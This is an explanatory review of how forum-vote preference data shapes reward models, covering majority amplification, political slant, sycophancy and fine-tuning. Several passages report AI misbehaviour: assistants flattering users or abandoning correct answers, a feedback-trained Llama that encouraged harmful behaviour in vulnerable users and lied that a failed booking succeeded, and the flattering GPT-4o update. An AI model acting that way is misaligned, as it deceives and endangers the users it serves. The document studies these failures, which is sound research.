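When a developer pays annotators, each person's preference is recorded more or less as a separate comparison. Forum datasets compare vote totals instead, so minority preferences can disappear before the preference model is trained.

In a thread with 101 voters, each with a 60% chance of preferring A and each upvoting only the answer they prefer, A gets more votes about 98% of the time. A preference model trained on the winners learns a gap of about 3.9 points, instead of the 0.41 that matches a 60% preference, and the policy then states A 98% of the time even with a penalty weight of 1. With 11 voters, A wins 75% of the time and the gap is 1.1 points. Threads with more voters therefore exaggerate a majority more.

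Stanford suggests keeping only pairs where the winner has at least twice the loser's score, but this filter makes the problem worse. In the thread with 101 voters, an answer needs 68 votes to qualify. A gets that many about 8% of the time, and B almost never does. The filter discards most of these threads, but A wins nearly all the pairs that remain.

In real threads, an unusually good answer for B can persuade some of A's supporters, and different threads attract different readers. B would therefore win more often than in this example, but the effect would still be in the same direction.

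### When some voters have more at stake

Forum votes also don't record how much an answer matters to each voter. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's judgments but isn't in the preference model's input, such as a voter's politics. They prove that a standard preference model trained on data with hidden context ranks answers by *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers is equally likely to be compared.

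Their example is an assistant that helps students apply to college. Most of the users who give feedback come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the benefit by 1 unit for 80% of users, because it wastes their time, and raises it by 20 units for the other 20%. The average user gains $0.2 \times 20 - 0.8 \times 1 = 3.2$ units. But each comparison records only which answer the user preferred, so the answer without the grant wins 80% of the time. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a policy that initially mentioned the grant half the time would end up mentioning it in about one in a million answers.

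More comparisons would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by average benefit using comparisons alone, because very different strengths of feeling can produce the same choices.

They also find that pooling works when hidden influences act like independent noise with the same distribution for every answer. The preference model then generally ranks answers by their average benefit. A voter's passing mood might behave like this, but party loyalty doesn't, because it raises a voter's opinion of one side's answer and lowers their opinion of the other's.

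Borda count can even favor a compromise. Suppose someone adds a balanced answer, C, that everyone ranks above the opposing side's answer. If more than one in six of A's supporters prefer C to A, then C beats A in most comparisons and gets the highest score. But a preference model could learn this only from threads where people had written balanced answers. A's supporters would also have a reason to downvote C even if they liked it, and Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is known to reward such tactical voting.

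As a remedy, they propose a preference model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range signaling disagreement. They tested it on Anthropic's comparisons, some judging helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which were which. In one version, the text of the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% for the helpfulness comparisons alone and 77% for the harmlessness ones. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected the unlabeled difference. It might detect partisan disagreement too, but probably not from vote data that records only which answer won a 60–40 split.

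### Who casts the votes

The majority among voters can differ from the majority among readers. For example, a forum might have 1,000 members, split evenly between A and B, with the 100 most active members casting half of all votes. If 70 of those 100 favor A, then A receives about 59% of the votes. By the formula above, a policy would then state A more than 97% of the time at a penalty weight of 0.1.

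Departures can have a similar effect. If a forum is split 60–40 and a quarter of the minority leaves, the majority's share rises to two thirds without anyone changing their mind. The remaining minority members then see their answers lose more often, which may encourage more of them to leave. Kumar and colleagues observe that new subreddits often form when part of a community splits off, sometimes over values. Each forum could therefore become more uniform even if Reddit as a whole did not.

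The effect of moderation is harder to predict. If moderators remove more of the minority's comments, some of its members may leave the forum, which would strengthen the majority. But datasets such as Anthropic's leave out deleted comments, so if moderators remove mostly bad ones, the minority's remaining comments will be better on average and may win more of their comparisons.

Pooling forums can also misrepresent how common each view is. In Kumar and colleagues' dataset, 52% of the training pairs come from 37 subreddits on gender and sexuality, and 18% come from 63 subreddits on politics, including r/Conservative, r/gunpolitics and r/SandersForPresident. A preference model trained on this pool would weight each community by how many usable pairs it produced, which has little to do with how many people share its views.

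Surveys of a site's users can't show how large these effects are, because the people who vote on a political thread may not resemble the site's users as a whole. Outside researchers would need volunteers to share their votes, as in the browser study by Glenski and colleagues. A developer who trains on public vote totals therefore can't tell whether a majority reflects the readers, a few active voters, or the users who stayed after the minority left.

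### Political slant in existing preference models

Researchers have measured slant in several public preference models, but most of those models learned from a mixture of sources. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested three public preference models on 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5. Each pair had a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic and in a similar style. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average, and the slant grew with model size.

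Forum votes can't explain the whole pattern. The smallest of the three models is a DeBERTa model, and the model card for OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* lists four training sets, none based on forum votes. The second model appears, from its name, to have been trained on Anthropic's paid comparisons. The third, UltraRM, had the strongest slant and drew about a quarter of its training pairs from Reddit votes, through the SHP dataset. But it was also the largest of the three, and most of its other pairs came from AI ratings, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the votes.

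The slant varied by topic. In a regression that pooled the three models, right-leaning statements scored about 1.4 points lower than left-leaning ones on climate change, but about 0.1 points higher on taxation.

Fulay and colleagues then trained Pythia models of three sizes without human preferences, using four datasets of true and false statements covering science, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. The datasets contained no forum votes. Less than about 2% of the material was political, and the researchers removed what they found. The trained models still scored left-leaning statements higher in 11 of 12 cases.

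The cause remains unclear. The researchers suspected that false statements and right-leaning ones might share a stylistic feature, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model using only short word sequences showed a matching slant on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets. Another possible source is the test statements, which GPT-3.5 may have written more persuasively for one side. A left-leaning score is therefore not evidence that a preference model learned its politics from a forum.

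In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven preference models with the US public on 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research surveys, and got rather different results. Elle had each model score every answer choice, then converted the scores into percentages, with higher scores becoming larger percentages. The match between a model and a group of respondents depends on how far one set of percentages would have to shift to equal the other. For example, if the answers on a four-point scale would have to move by 0.6 of a step on average, the match is $1 - 0.6/3 = 0.8$.

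The models best matched Southerners with less formal education. They matched people with strong political ideologies and members of some religious groups less well. Some models matched people better overall than others, but the order of the groups from best to worst matched was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67.

The method may partly explain these results. A model that scores all the choices about equally produces nearly even percentages, which will be closer to the answers of a group whose members disagree than to those of a group with firm, shared opinions. A good match with a group therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model favors that group's views.

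At least two of Elle's seven models, UltraRM and OpenAssistant's *Pythia 6.9B Based Reward Model*, learned partly from forum votes. The OpenAssistant model card lists SHP among six training sources. According to the card, the model used only a tenth of Anthropic's comparisons, but the card gives no such limit for SHP, so votes may make up a large part of the mixture. However, SHP's votes, many of them on cooking or engineering questions, would have taught either model much less about partisan loyalties than votes from r/Conservative or r/AskLiberal would.

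UltraRM appears in both studies. It leans left when choosing between paired statements, but it belongs to a set of models that best match less-educated Southerners on survey questions. The tests measure different things, so both results can be true, but they show that one test can't establish a model's politics.

Newer work covers more models but measures social stereotypes instead of political slant. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested 27 models, including the version of WorldPM-72B trained only on Stack Exchange votes. One test measures whether a model prefers a stereotypical continuation of a sentence or one that contradicts the stereotype. Another changes only the pronoun in a sentence about someone at work. The table converts their results for three models into percentages, where 50% would mean no preference.

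| Preference model | Forum votes in training | Prefers the stereotype | Prefers "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldPM-72B | all of it | 55% | 59% |
| UltraRM-13B | about a quarter | 68% | 23% |
| Tulu-2.5-13B-UF | apparently none (AI ratings) | 62% | 54% |

WorldPM, the model trained only on votes, had the weakest preference for stereotypes of the three. That is mildly reassuring about Stack Exchange, but WorldPM is also more than five times the size of the others, which may explain the difference. The pronoun results are less reliable. Adding an instruction to complete the sentence changed between 9% and 32% of the choices in the five models the researchers checked.

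Ghazaryan and Dönmez also found that the family of the underlying language model predicted stereotype avoidance better than benchmark rank did. This fits evidence from Christian and colleagues that preference models inherit some of their values from the language models they are built on.

### When the majority deserves its weight

Amplifying a majority is useful when the majority is right. If A is factually correct and each of the 101 voters independently has a 60% chance of recognizing this, A wins about 98% of the time. The calculation is the same as in the political example, where the minority lost out. This is the argument of Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem, and it is a strong argument for training on votes about facts.

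Condorcet's jury theorem requires voters to judge independently and to be right more often than wrong. Early votes influence later ones, so voters aren't fully independent, and when a misconception is widespread, most voters are wrong. If each of 101 independent voters has a 40% chance of choosing the right answer out of two, the majority chooses the wrong one about 98% of the time. On questions of value, such as whether taxes should rise, there may be no correct answer, and optimizing for votes only makes the assistant more one-sided.

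Removing every difference in scores between left-leaning and right-leaning statements would also be a mistake, because some questions mix facts and values. If a left-leaning statement about climate change scores higher because it is accurate, correcting the "slant" would make the preference model worse. Fulay and colleagues' tests can't distinguish that case from a preference for one side's policies.

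WorldPM was trained on Stack Exchange data, which has little to do with politics. Most Stack Exchange sites cover subjects such as programming and mathematics, where few answers are partisan and the community priors that matter are more likely to concern programming languages than political parties. This is a reason for optimism, but it doesn't rule out a political slant, because the truthfulness experiment shows that a preference model can acquire one from training data with almost no political content.

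A preference model trained on paid annotators' judgments instead of votes would not be neutral either. Annotators have political views too, and developers usually hire far fewer of them than a large forum has voters. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which language models leaned somewhat to the right before fine-tuning and to the left afterwards. Training on votes could strengthen or weaken such a slant, depending on the forum. Including the voters' community in the preference model's input, or rewarding answers that opposing groups both approve of, might reduce the majority's influence.

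A direct test would measure a policy's politics before and after training on a vote-based reward. Scott and Roberts could have done this with their six karma-trained models, but they left political bias for future work, while warning that karma may carry "demographic skews". Their setup would probably have hidden much of the effect anyway. If their preference model gave a reply for view A a 60% chance of success and a reply for view B a 40% chance, the rewards would differ by only 0.2 points. With their penalty weight of 0.5, a policy that started evenly split would end up favoring A by odds of $e^{0.2/0.5}$, or about 1.5 to 1, so it would state A about 60% of the time. A test with a lighter penalty, on votes from openly political forums, would show much more clearly whether training turns a majority view into a near-unanimous one.

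## Whether pleasing a crowd leads to flattering the user

An assistant is *sycophantic* when it tells users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good advice. Forum votes come mostly from onlookers. If someone asks a cooking forum whether chicken left out overnight is still safe, hundreds of readers may vote on the answers, and hardly any of them are deciding whether to eat it. They gain nothing from a comforting answer and may enjoy a blunt one. A thumbs-up in a chatbot comes from the person who asked, who may badly want to hear that the chicken is safe. Most of the evidence that feedback leads to sycophancy concerns ratings by askers, so it applies to forum votes only if answers that please the asker also tend to appeal to onlookers.

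### How onlookers' votes could reward agreement

The asker directly affects an answer's score in datasets that count acceptance, such as Anthropic's and WorldPM's. If askers tend to accept answers that confirm what they already thought, those answers gain an advantage.

Askers and voters may also be alike. People who post on a political forum often share its majority view, so voters who reward their own opinion reward the asker's too. The same may happen with personal disputes. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) examines 126,716 comments on r/AmITheAsshole, a subreddit where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The commenters' age and gender are known, and the paper reports that bias between groups predicts their judgments. If commenters are kinder to posters like themselves, members of a forum who resemble one another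 will judge a poster more kindly than a panel of strangers would.

Pooling forums could turn this overlap into a general rule that answers agreeing with the asker win. Suppose a dataset combines two forums of equal size. Answers for view A always win on one, answers for view B always win on the other, and 80% of askers on each share the local majority's view. Across the pool, A wins half the time, so favoring A doesn't help a preference model that isn't given the forum's name. But the answer that agrees with the asker wins 80% of the time. A model that can infer the asker's view from the question would learn to add 1.4 points for agreement, even though no voter cared about pleasing an asker. In this example, including the forum's name in the model's input, as Kumar and colleagues did, would remove the incentive, because the name predicts the winner better than the asker's view does.

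A model could also learn to favor agreement from questions of fact. Many people who state a belief in a question are right, and a good answer confirms it. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that data with many correct claims can teach a model to link agreement with reward, even when the agreement was rewarded for good reasons. Threads where a correction gets more upvotes than a reply that goes along with the asker's mistake would teach the opposite, so the effect depends largely on how common those threads are.

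### Ratings by the people who asked

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic tested five assistants for sycophancy and found it in all of them. When a user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. A tentative wrong suggestion from the user lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Llama 2 also has the clearest documented use of forum votes, but the five assistants differed in so many ways that the comparison can't identify the cause.

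To find out whether human feedback rewards this behavior, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of responses that Anthropic had paid workers to compare. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. A simple statistical model predicted the workers' choices from these labels and was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

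The workers in that dataset chatted with the model and judged its replies to their own messages. The result therefore shows what people reward when they are the ones asking, and even then the effect is modest.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, distinguished agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong, which the 2023 analysis did not do. An AI grader first assessed whether the user's claim was right, then how far each response agreed with it. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the percentage in which it was the less agreeable one.

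| Source of the comparisons | All claims | Correct factual claims | Mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's paid workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena visitors | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and agreeing with a correct claim isn't flattery. The exception is the 23.4-point preference among Arena visitors, who were rating answers to their own questions and seem to have disliked hearing that they had behaved badly. Their preference for agreement also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points on low-stakes claims to 16.3 on high-stakes ones. Among Anthropic's workers, who were playing users, it shrank from 12.5 to 2.9. The three groups saw different questions and had different instructions, so these gaps can't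 be attributed to the rater's role alone. But they do show that human feedback on flattery varies between groups, so it is risky to assume that forum voters share the taste of chatbot users.

### What optimization did with Claude 2's preference model

A preference for agreement in the data doesn't guarantee a more sycophantic policy. Sharma and colleagues optimized answers against the preference model behind Claude 2 and measured three behaviors: changing an answer to suit a user's suggestion, repeating a user's mistake (such as crediting a famous poem to the wrong poet), and praising a text more warmly when the user claimed to like it or to have written it.

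Optimizing for the same preference model's scores increased some forms of sycophancy and reduced others. Best-of-N sampling, which selected from up to 32 drafts by an earlier Claude model, made the chosen answers less likely to follow a user's wrong suggestions or repeat a user's mistakes. During the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and gave more biased praise. The two methods used different prompts and starting models, and reinforcement learning can optimize much more strongly for the preference model's scores. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed to it.

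Best-of-N sampling with the same preference model chose less sycophantic responses when the researchers added a short exchange to the start of each conversation, in which the user asked for truthful answers and the assistant agreed. The model could evidently distinguish truth from flattery to some degree but gave the difference less weight by default.

### Onlookers who can't tell who is right

One of Sharma and colleagues' tests is closer to a forum, because the people judging the replies had not written the prompts and did not necessarily share the misconceptions in them. The researchers wrote prompts in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. Crowd workers without internet access then chose between a reply that corrected the user and one that convincingly agreed. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognize.

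These workers had no self-image to protect, so when they chose the flattering reply, it had probably persuaded them. Onlookers can therefore reward sycophancy by mistake. The test was severe, since the researchers had selected each flattering reply from 4,096 drafts for its high score from a preference model. Forum voters rarely see replies so polished. They can also look things up and read other people's corrections, though many don't.

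Claude 2's preference model rated a flattering reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model usually rated the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the flattering reply 45% of the time.

The theory developed by Shapira and colleagues helps explain why good explanations count for so much. They trace a preference model's taste for agreement back to the raters by comparing every agreeing answer with every correcting one, taking the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and averaging:

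$$B = \text{average of } \ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer wins})}{P(\text{correcting answer wins})}$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, the preference model scores agreeing answers higher on average exactly when $B$, the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correction, is positive. Agreeing answers can win most comparisons and still score lower on average. Suppose nine out of ten corrections are curt and lose to agreeing answers 60% of the time, while the tenth is so well explained that it wins 99% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of all comparisons, but $B$ is $0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60$, or about −0.09, so corrections score slightly higher on average.

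Optimization widens this small lead because it favors the best corrections over the typical ones. In the example, a policy that starts out agreeing half the time would end up agreeing only about 9% of the time at a KL penalty weight of 1. Training on votes from an expert forum, where a few members write excellent corrections and voters recognize them, could reduce a policy's flattery even if weaker corrections often lose. On a forum without such members, the same process would favor agreement.

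Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that preference training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. People tend to favor answers that match their own beliefs, and someone who has just stated a misconception certainly holds it, while an independent rater may not. If the conjecture is right, forum votes should produce less flattery than thumbs-up ratings from users, except when the forum shares the asker's mistake.

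They have not tested the conjecture, but Stack Exchange would be a convenient place to do so because it records both which answer the asker accepted and how everyone else voted. Researchers could train one preference model on the accepted answers and another on the highest-voted answers to the same questions, then compare how much each model rewards agreement with a mistaken premise. Because people vote differently after an answer has been accepted, the comparison should use only votes cast before then.

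### Training directly on users' reactions

The most alarming experiment used feedback from the person asking. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by language models. The model started with ordinary safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the scenarios. Within a few rounds, it learned to encourage users who wanted to hear that their drug use or violence was fine, and to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. When a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to lie that the booking had gone through.

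The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-like scenario reward harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The policy learned to recognize the vulnerable minority from details in their backgrounds and encouraged harmful behavior only in them. The sycophancy tests by Sharma and colleagues showed no change, because they weren't written for that minority.

Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. One attempt raised the share of safety data in the training mix to as much as 75%, but this barely reduced the harmful encouragement. In the booking scenario, a second AI model screened out bad conversations before each round. This stopped the lies about completed bookings, but the policy began to talk users out of booking instead.

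A policy trained on forum votes lacks the information that made this targeting possible. Its input includes the asker's message but nothing about the strangers whose tastes determine the reward. Williams and colleagues make the same point about paid annotators: a policy can learn tricks that work on raters in general, but it usually can't adapt to the individual who will do the rating. The researchers also designed the simulated users to reward bad advice. The experiment shows how a policy responds to such feedback, but real users may give it less often.

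The best-known real case is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's early assessment, a new reward based on users' ratings, combined with several other changes, weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial by itself. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

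OpenAI's checks failed for a related reason. In a trial before release, a small group of users liked the new model, as people who are being flattered usually do. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process did not test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the positive results. A developer who used forum votes for both training and testing would miss the same problem, because the test would reward whatever the training had exaggerated.

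The episode is strong evidence that users' ratings can make a production model flatter them, but weak evidence about forum votes, because the people giving the ratings were the ones being flattered.

Flattery can also arise without human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed written criteria for values such as supportiveness. Another AI model wrote the criteria for "social harmony", which rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, models rewarded for such values wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for models rewarded for the opposite values.

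The researchers also gave 14 existing models a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. This raised wrongful agreement by 7 percentage points on average, from almost nothing for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The votes in an assistant's training data are therefore only one of several possible causes when it flatters someone.

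### Forum verdicts and assistants' verdicts

Commenters on r/AmITheAsshole are often much harsher than assistants, which is some evidence that optimizing for a crowd's upvotes doesn't teach flattery. In one case, a visitor to a park without trash bins had left bags of trash hanging from a tree branch. The top comment said the visitor was in the wrong and should have taken the trash home. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable" and blamed the park.

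*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 models with people on 2,000 posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. It measured how often replies validated the poster's feelings, avoided clear guidance or accepted the poster's version of events. On average, the models did these things 46 percentage points more often than the top-voted human comments. On a separate set of open-ended requests for advice, models validated the user's feelings in 72% of replies, while people did so in 22%. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did.

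However, choosing only posts where the forum blamed the poster makes the human verdicts look strict. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study with eight models, allows a fairer comparison because it also includes 2,000 posts where the forum cleared the poster. The table shows how often some of the models blamed the poster when they had to give a one-word verdict. The last column averages the other two.

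| Judge | Posts the forum blamed | Posts the forum cleared | All posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forum | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 5% | 26.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | 35% | 21% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 55% | 15% | 35% |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 44% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82% | 47% | 64.5% |
| Average of all eight models | 56% | 25% | 40.5% |

When the forum blamed the poster, the average model cleared them 44% of the time. But across both the posts where the forum blamed the poster and those where it didn't, the average model assigned blame only about ten percentage points less often than the forum, so part of the 44% was ordinary disagreement about who was right. GPT-4o was clearly lenient, while Gemini was stricter than the forum.

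The balanced sample doesn't reflect the forum's usual mix of verdicts. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work which found that r/AmITheAsshole judges posters not at fault disproportionately often. In a preference model's training data drawn from ordinary threads, comments siding with the poster would therefore win more often than they lost. If they won three quarters of the comparisons decided by the verdict, a model that couldn't tell from the stories who was at fault would add 1.1 points to a response's score for siding with the person asking. Training on the forum's votes can therefore make a preference model lenient even if the forum is harsher than GPT-4o about people who behaved badly.

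Votes may also be weak evidence of how people judge the warm tone that assistants use. Most forum comments are blunter than an assistant's replies, so voters usually choose between blunt comments. A preference model trained on those choices would have to extrapolate when it scored a long, sympathetic reply. Ratings of chatbot answers, by contrast, include many such replies. In 1,404 requests for personal advice from three preference datasets, Cheng and colleagues found significantly more emotional validation and indirect language in the preferred responses. They found no difference in how often those responses accepted the user's framing.

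A model that disagrees with a forum may be flattering the user, or it may just have different moral standards. To separate the two, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts where the forum had cleared the poster and used GPT-4o to rewrite each one from the other side's point of view. A model with consistent standards should back only one side. On average, the models told both sides that they were not in the wrong in 48% of cases.

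That figure is probably too high. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a student project, found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details. If a rewrite leaves out what the wrongdoer did, clearing both narrators may be reasonable. Using only faithful rewrites lowered the measured rate by 13 percentage points, but substantial sycophancy remained. Wang also found a lower rate in DeepSeek R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, than in DeepSeek V3 (49% against 66%).

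One-word verdicts are also an imperfect guide to the advice people receive. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reanalyzed 14,375 replies from the ELEPHANT data and found that a model's one-word verdict matched the judgment implied by its longer reply only 72.1% of the time. A model may say the poster was not at fault when forced to choose, but explain in a longer reply what the poster should have done differently.

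### Sycophancy in the karma-trained models

Only the KARMA experiment measured sycophancy before and after training on forum votes. Scott and Roberts thought Reddit's echo chambers might reward agreement, so they tested their six models on a benchmark that measures how much a model mirrors the user's beliefs. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Score before training | Change after chat prompts | Change after Reddit threads |
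|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.482 | −0.099 | −0.300 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.470 | −0.115 | −0.260 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.998 | +0.013 | +0.105 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.001 | −0.012 | +0.002 |
| Pythia 1B | −0.002 | −0.010 | +0.005 |
| Pythia 6.9B | −0.003 | −0.007 | +0.005 |

Sycophancy scores fell in five of the six models after training on chat prompts, but the overall change was not statistically significant. If rises and falls were equally likely, scores would fall in at least five of six models about 11% of the time. The three Pythia models stayed near zero, so they had almost no sycophancy to reduce. The paper's text calls LLaMA 8B's increase after training on chat prompts large, but the score rose by only 0.013, compared with 0.105 after training on Reddit threads.

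The only large falls were in the two Falcon models, which also supply the clearest evidence that karma made answers less truthful. If both changes are real, the models became less accurate without becoming more deferential to the user, as one would expect if voters reward appealing answers but don't care whether the asker likes them. But without a comparison run on some other reward, the falls might have come from the training procedure rather than from karma.

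Giving the preference model the subreddit's name and the time of posting reversed Falcon 1B's improvement, raising its score to 0.593, but made almost no difference for Pythia 1B. In the two-forum example, knowing the forum removed the reward for agreement. The Falcon result does not necessarily contradict this, because the example compares answers within a thread, while Scott and Roberts trained on single comments.

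### What is known about Anthropic's later preference models

Claude 2's sycophancy isn't evidence for or against training on forum votes, because the published description of its preference model neither mentions votes nor rules them out. Sharma and colleagues write that the preference model learned from human judgments of helpfulness and AI judgments of harmlessness, and that the human judgments included the paid comparisons they analyzed. Anthropic's early papers do describe pretraining preference models on forum votes, and the company has since published some of the most detailed research on sycophancy, but this doesn't establish that training on Reddit votes made Claude flatter users.

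## Whether curated fine-tuning erases what a preference model learned from votes

Developers who pretrain a preference model on votes rely on curated fine-tuning to correct the errors it learns from them. If this works, forum users' taste for confident or agreeable answers hardly matters, because the preference model loses it before the policy starts training. In the earlier worked example, fine-tuning only had to shrink the weight on appeal by about a sixth to stop quality from falling.

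No published study seems to have measured how much curated fine-tuning reduces what a preference model learned from votes. The nearest evidence comes from studies of accuracy, of values inherited from language models, and of image classifiers. It suggests that fine-tuning removes learned patterns that the new data contradicts but may leave patterns that the data doesn't test.

### Unlearning a forum's ranking

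Askell and colleagues noticed in 2021 that a forum's ranking could interfere with later training. They fine-tuned preference models on seven tasks, including choosing the better of two summaries, picking the sensible continuation of a text, and making several kinds of moral judgment. Pretraining on votes helped large models a good deal with 500 fine-tuning pairs and less with 5,000. Models with fewer than about a billion parameters didn't seem to benefit at 500 pairs.

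After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on the "good" and "bad" labels described earlier were about 5 points more accurate on average than models pretrained directly on the forum's ranking. After 5,000 pairs, the difference was 2 points.

The researchers used meaningless symbols to test their idea that a model has to unlearn a forum's ranking. They put all 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters in a random order and trained preference models to pick the higher-ranked of two. Some of the models had first trained on a faulty copy of the order, made by swapping randomly chosen symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. The table shows roughly how much damage each number of swaps would do.

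| Random swaps | Symbols out of place | Pairs still in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 98% |
| 40 | 11% | 93% |
| 160 | 38% | 77% |
| 640 | 85% | 55% |

The more scrambled the first order was, the more examples a model needed to learn the correct one. Beyond a certain point, models needed fewer examples if they had not been pretrained at all. After 640 swaps the two orders agree on only 55% of pairs, barely more than unrelated orders would, so a model that had learned the first order had to correct much of it and could reuse little. Models that had learned only which symbols belonged in the top half did about as well as those pretrained with 40 swaps.

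The experiment shows that an old ranking can slow the learning of a new one, but not that the effect is permanent. Ranking symbols also differs from judging answers. Each symbol has its own rank, and the new training data covered the whole list, whereas a preference for confident wording is a single rule that applies to every answer. That preference might disappear quickly if the curated pairs contradict it, or remain if they don't.

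Another result in the same paper relates more closely to the worry about style. When Askell and colleagues pretrained a model on the preference loss alone, it did better than an ordinary model when there was very little fine-tuning data, but worse as the data grew. This disadvantage disappeared when the model also had to predict the text of each winning answer, although text prediction alone was little better than no pretraining. They hypothesize that a model trained only to pick winners tends to learn "trivial" features, such as length or how often certain words appear, which don't carry over to other tasks.

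If they are right, a shortcut learned from votes lasted long enough to hurt the fine-tuned model. But they inferred the shortcut from lower accuracy and didn't check whether the fine-tuned model still favored long answers. WorldPM was also trained on the preference loss alone, yet it usually helped later fine-tuning. It used newer base models and more pairs, and its reliance on length fell during training.

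The researchers pretrained one model on Reddit and another on Stack Exchange, then fine-tuned both on the same summaries. Combining the two models' scores raised accuracy by only about half a point. If the models had kept the quirks of their own forums, they would have made different mistakes, and combining them should have helped more.

In the other experiment, the researchers replaced the losing Reddit comments with machine-written ones. Pretraining on these pairs carried over much better to a test in which every wrong answer is machine-written. The model had apparently learned to recognize machine-written text and kept that ability through fine-tuning, where it was useful.

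### Gains that shrink as curated data grows

Wang and colleagues ran the largest comparison of preference models with and without vote pretraining. They fine-tuned both kinds on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs judged by trained annotators), UltraFeedback (about 100,000 pairs with AI ratings) and RLHFlow (about 800,000 pairs pooled from other datasets).

The most telling results come from OffsetBias, a test whose wrong answers read well but contain errors or miss the point. After fine-tuning on HelpSteer2, the 72-billion-parameter model scored 89.8% with vote pretraining and 83.1% without it. The table shows the percentage-point gain from vote pretraining for each curated dataset. The "corrected" rows use scores adjusted for length and formatting.

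| Preference model | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 billion parameters, corrected | +6.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| 72 billion parameters, uncorrected | +9.5 | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, corrected | +7.7 | +1.3 | +2.3 |
| 7 billion parameters, uncorrected | +18.6 | +5.2 | +7.0 |

By 800,000 fine-tuning pairs, the larger model no longer benefited from vote pretraining. This alone doesn't prove that it forgot anything, because a large curated dataset may teach the same skill to a model that never saw the votes. But there are signs of forgetting in WorldPM's OffsetBias score, which fell from about 90% before fine-tuning to 87.5% after fine-tuning on the largest dataset, close to the 87.9% of the model without vote pretraining. Wang and colleagues suggest that simple features are easily disrupted, leaving performance "approaching that of the fine-tuning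 datasets".

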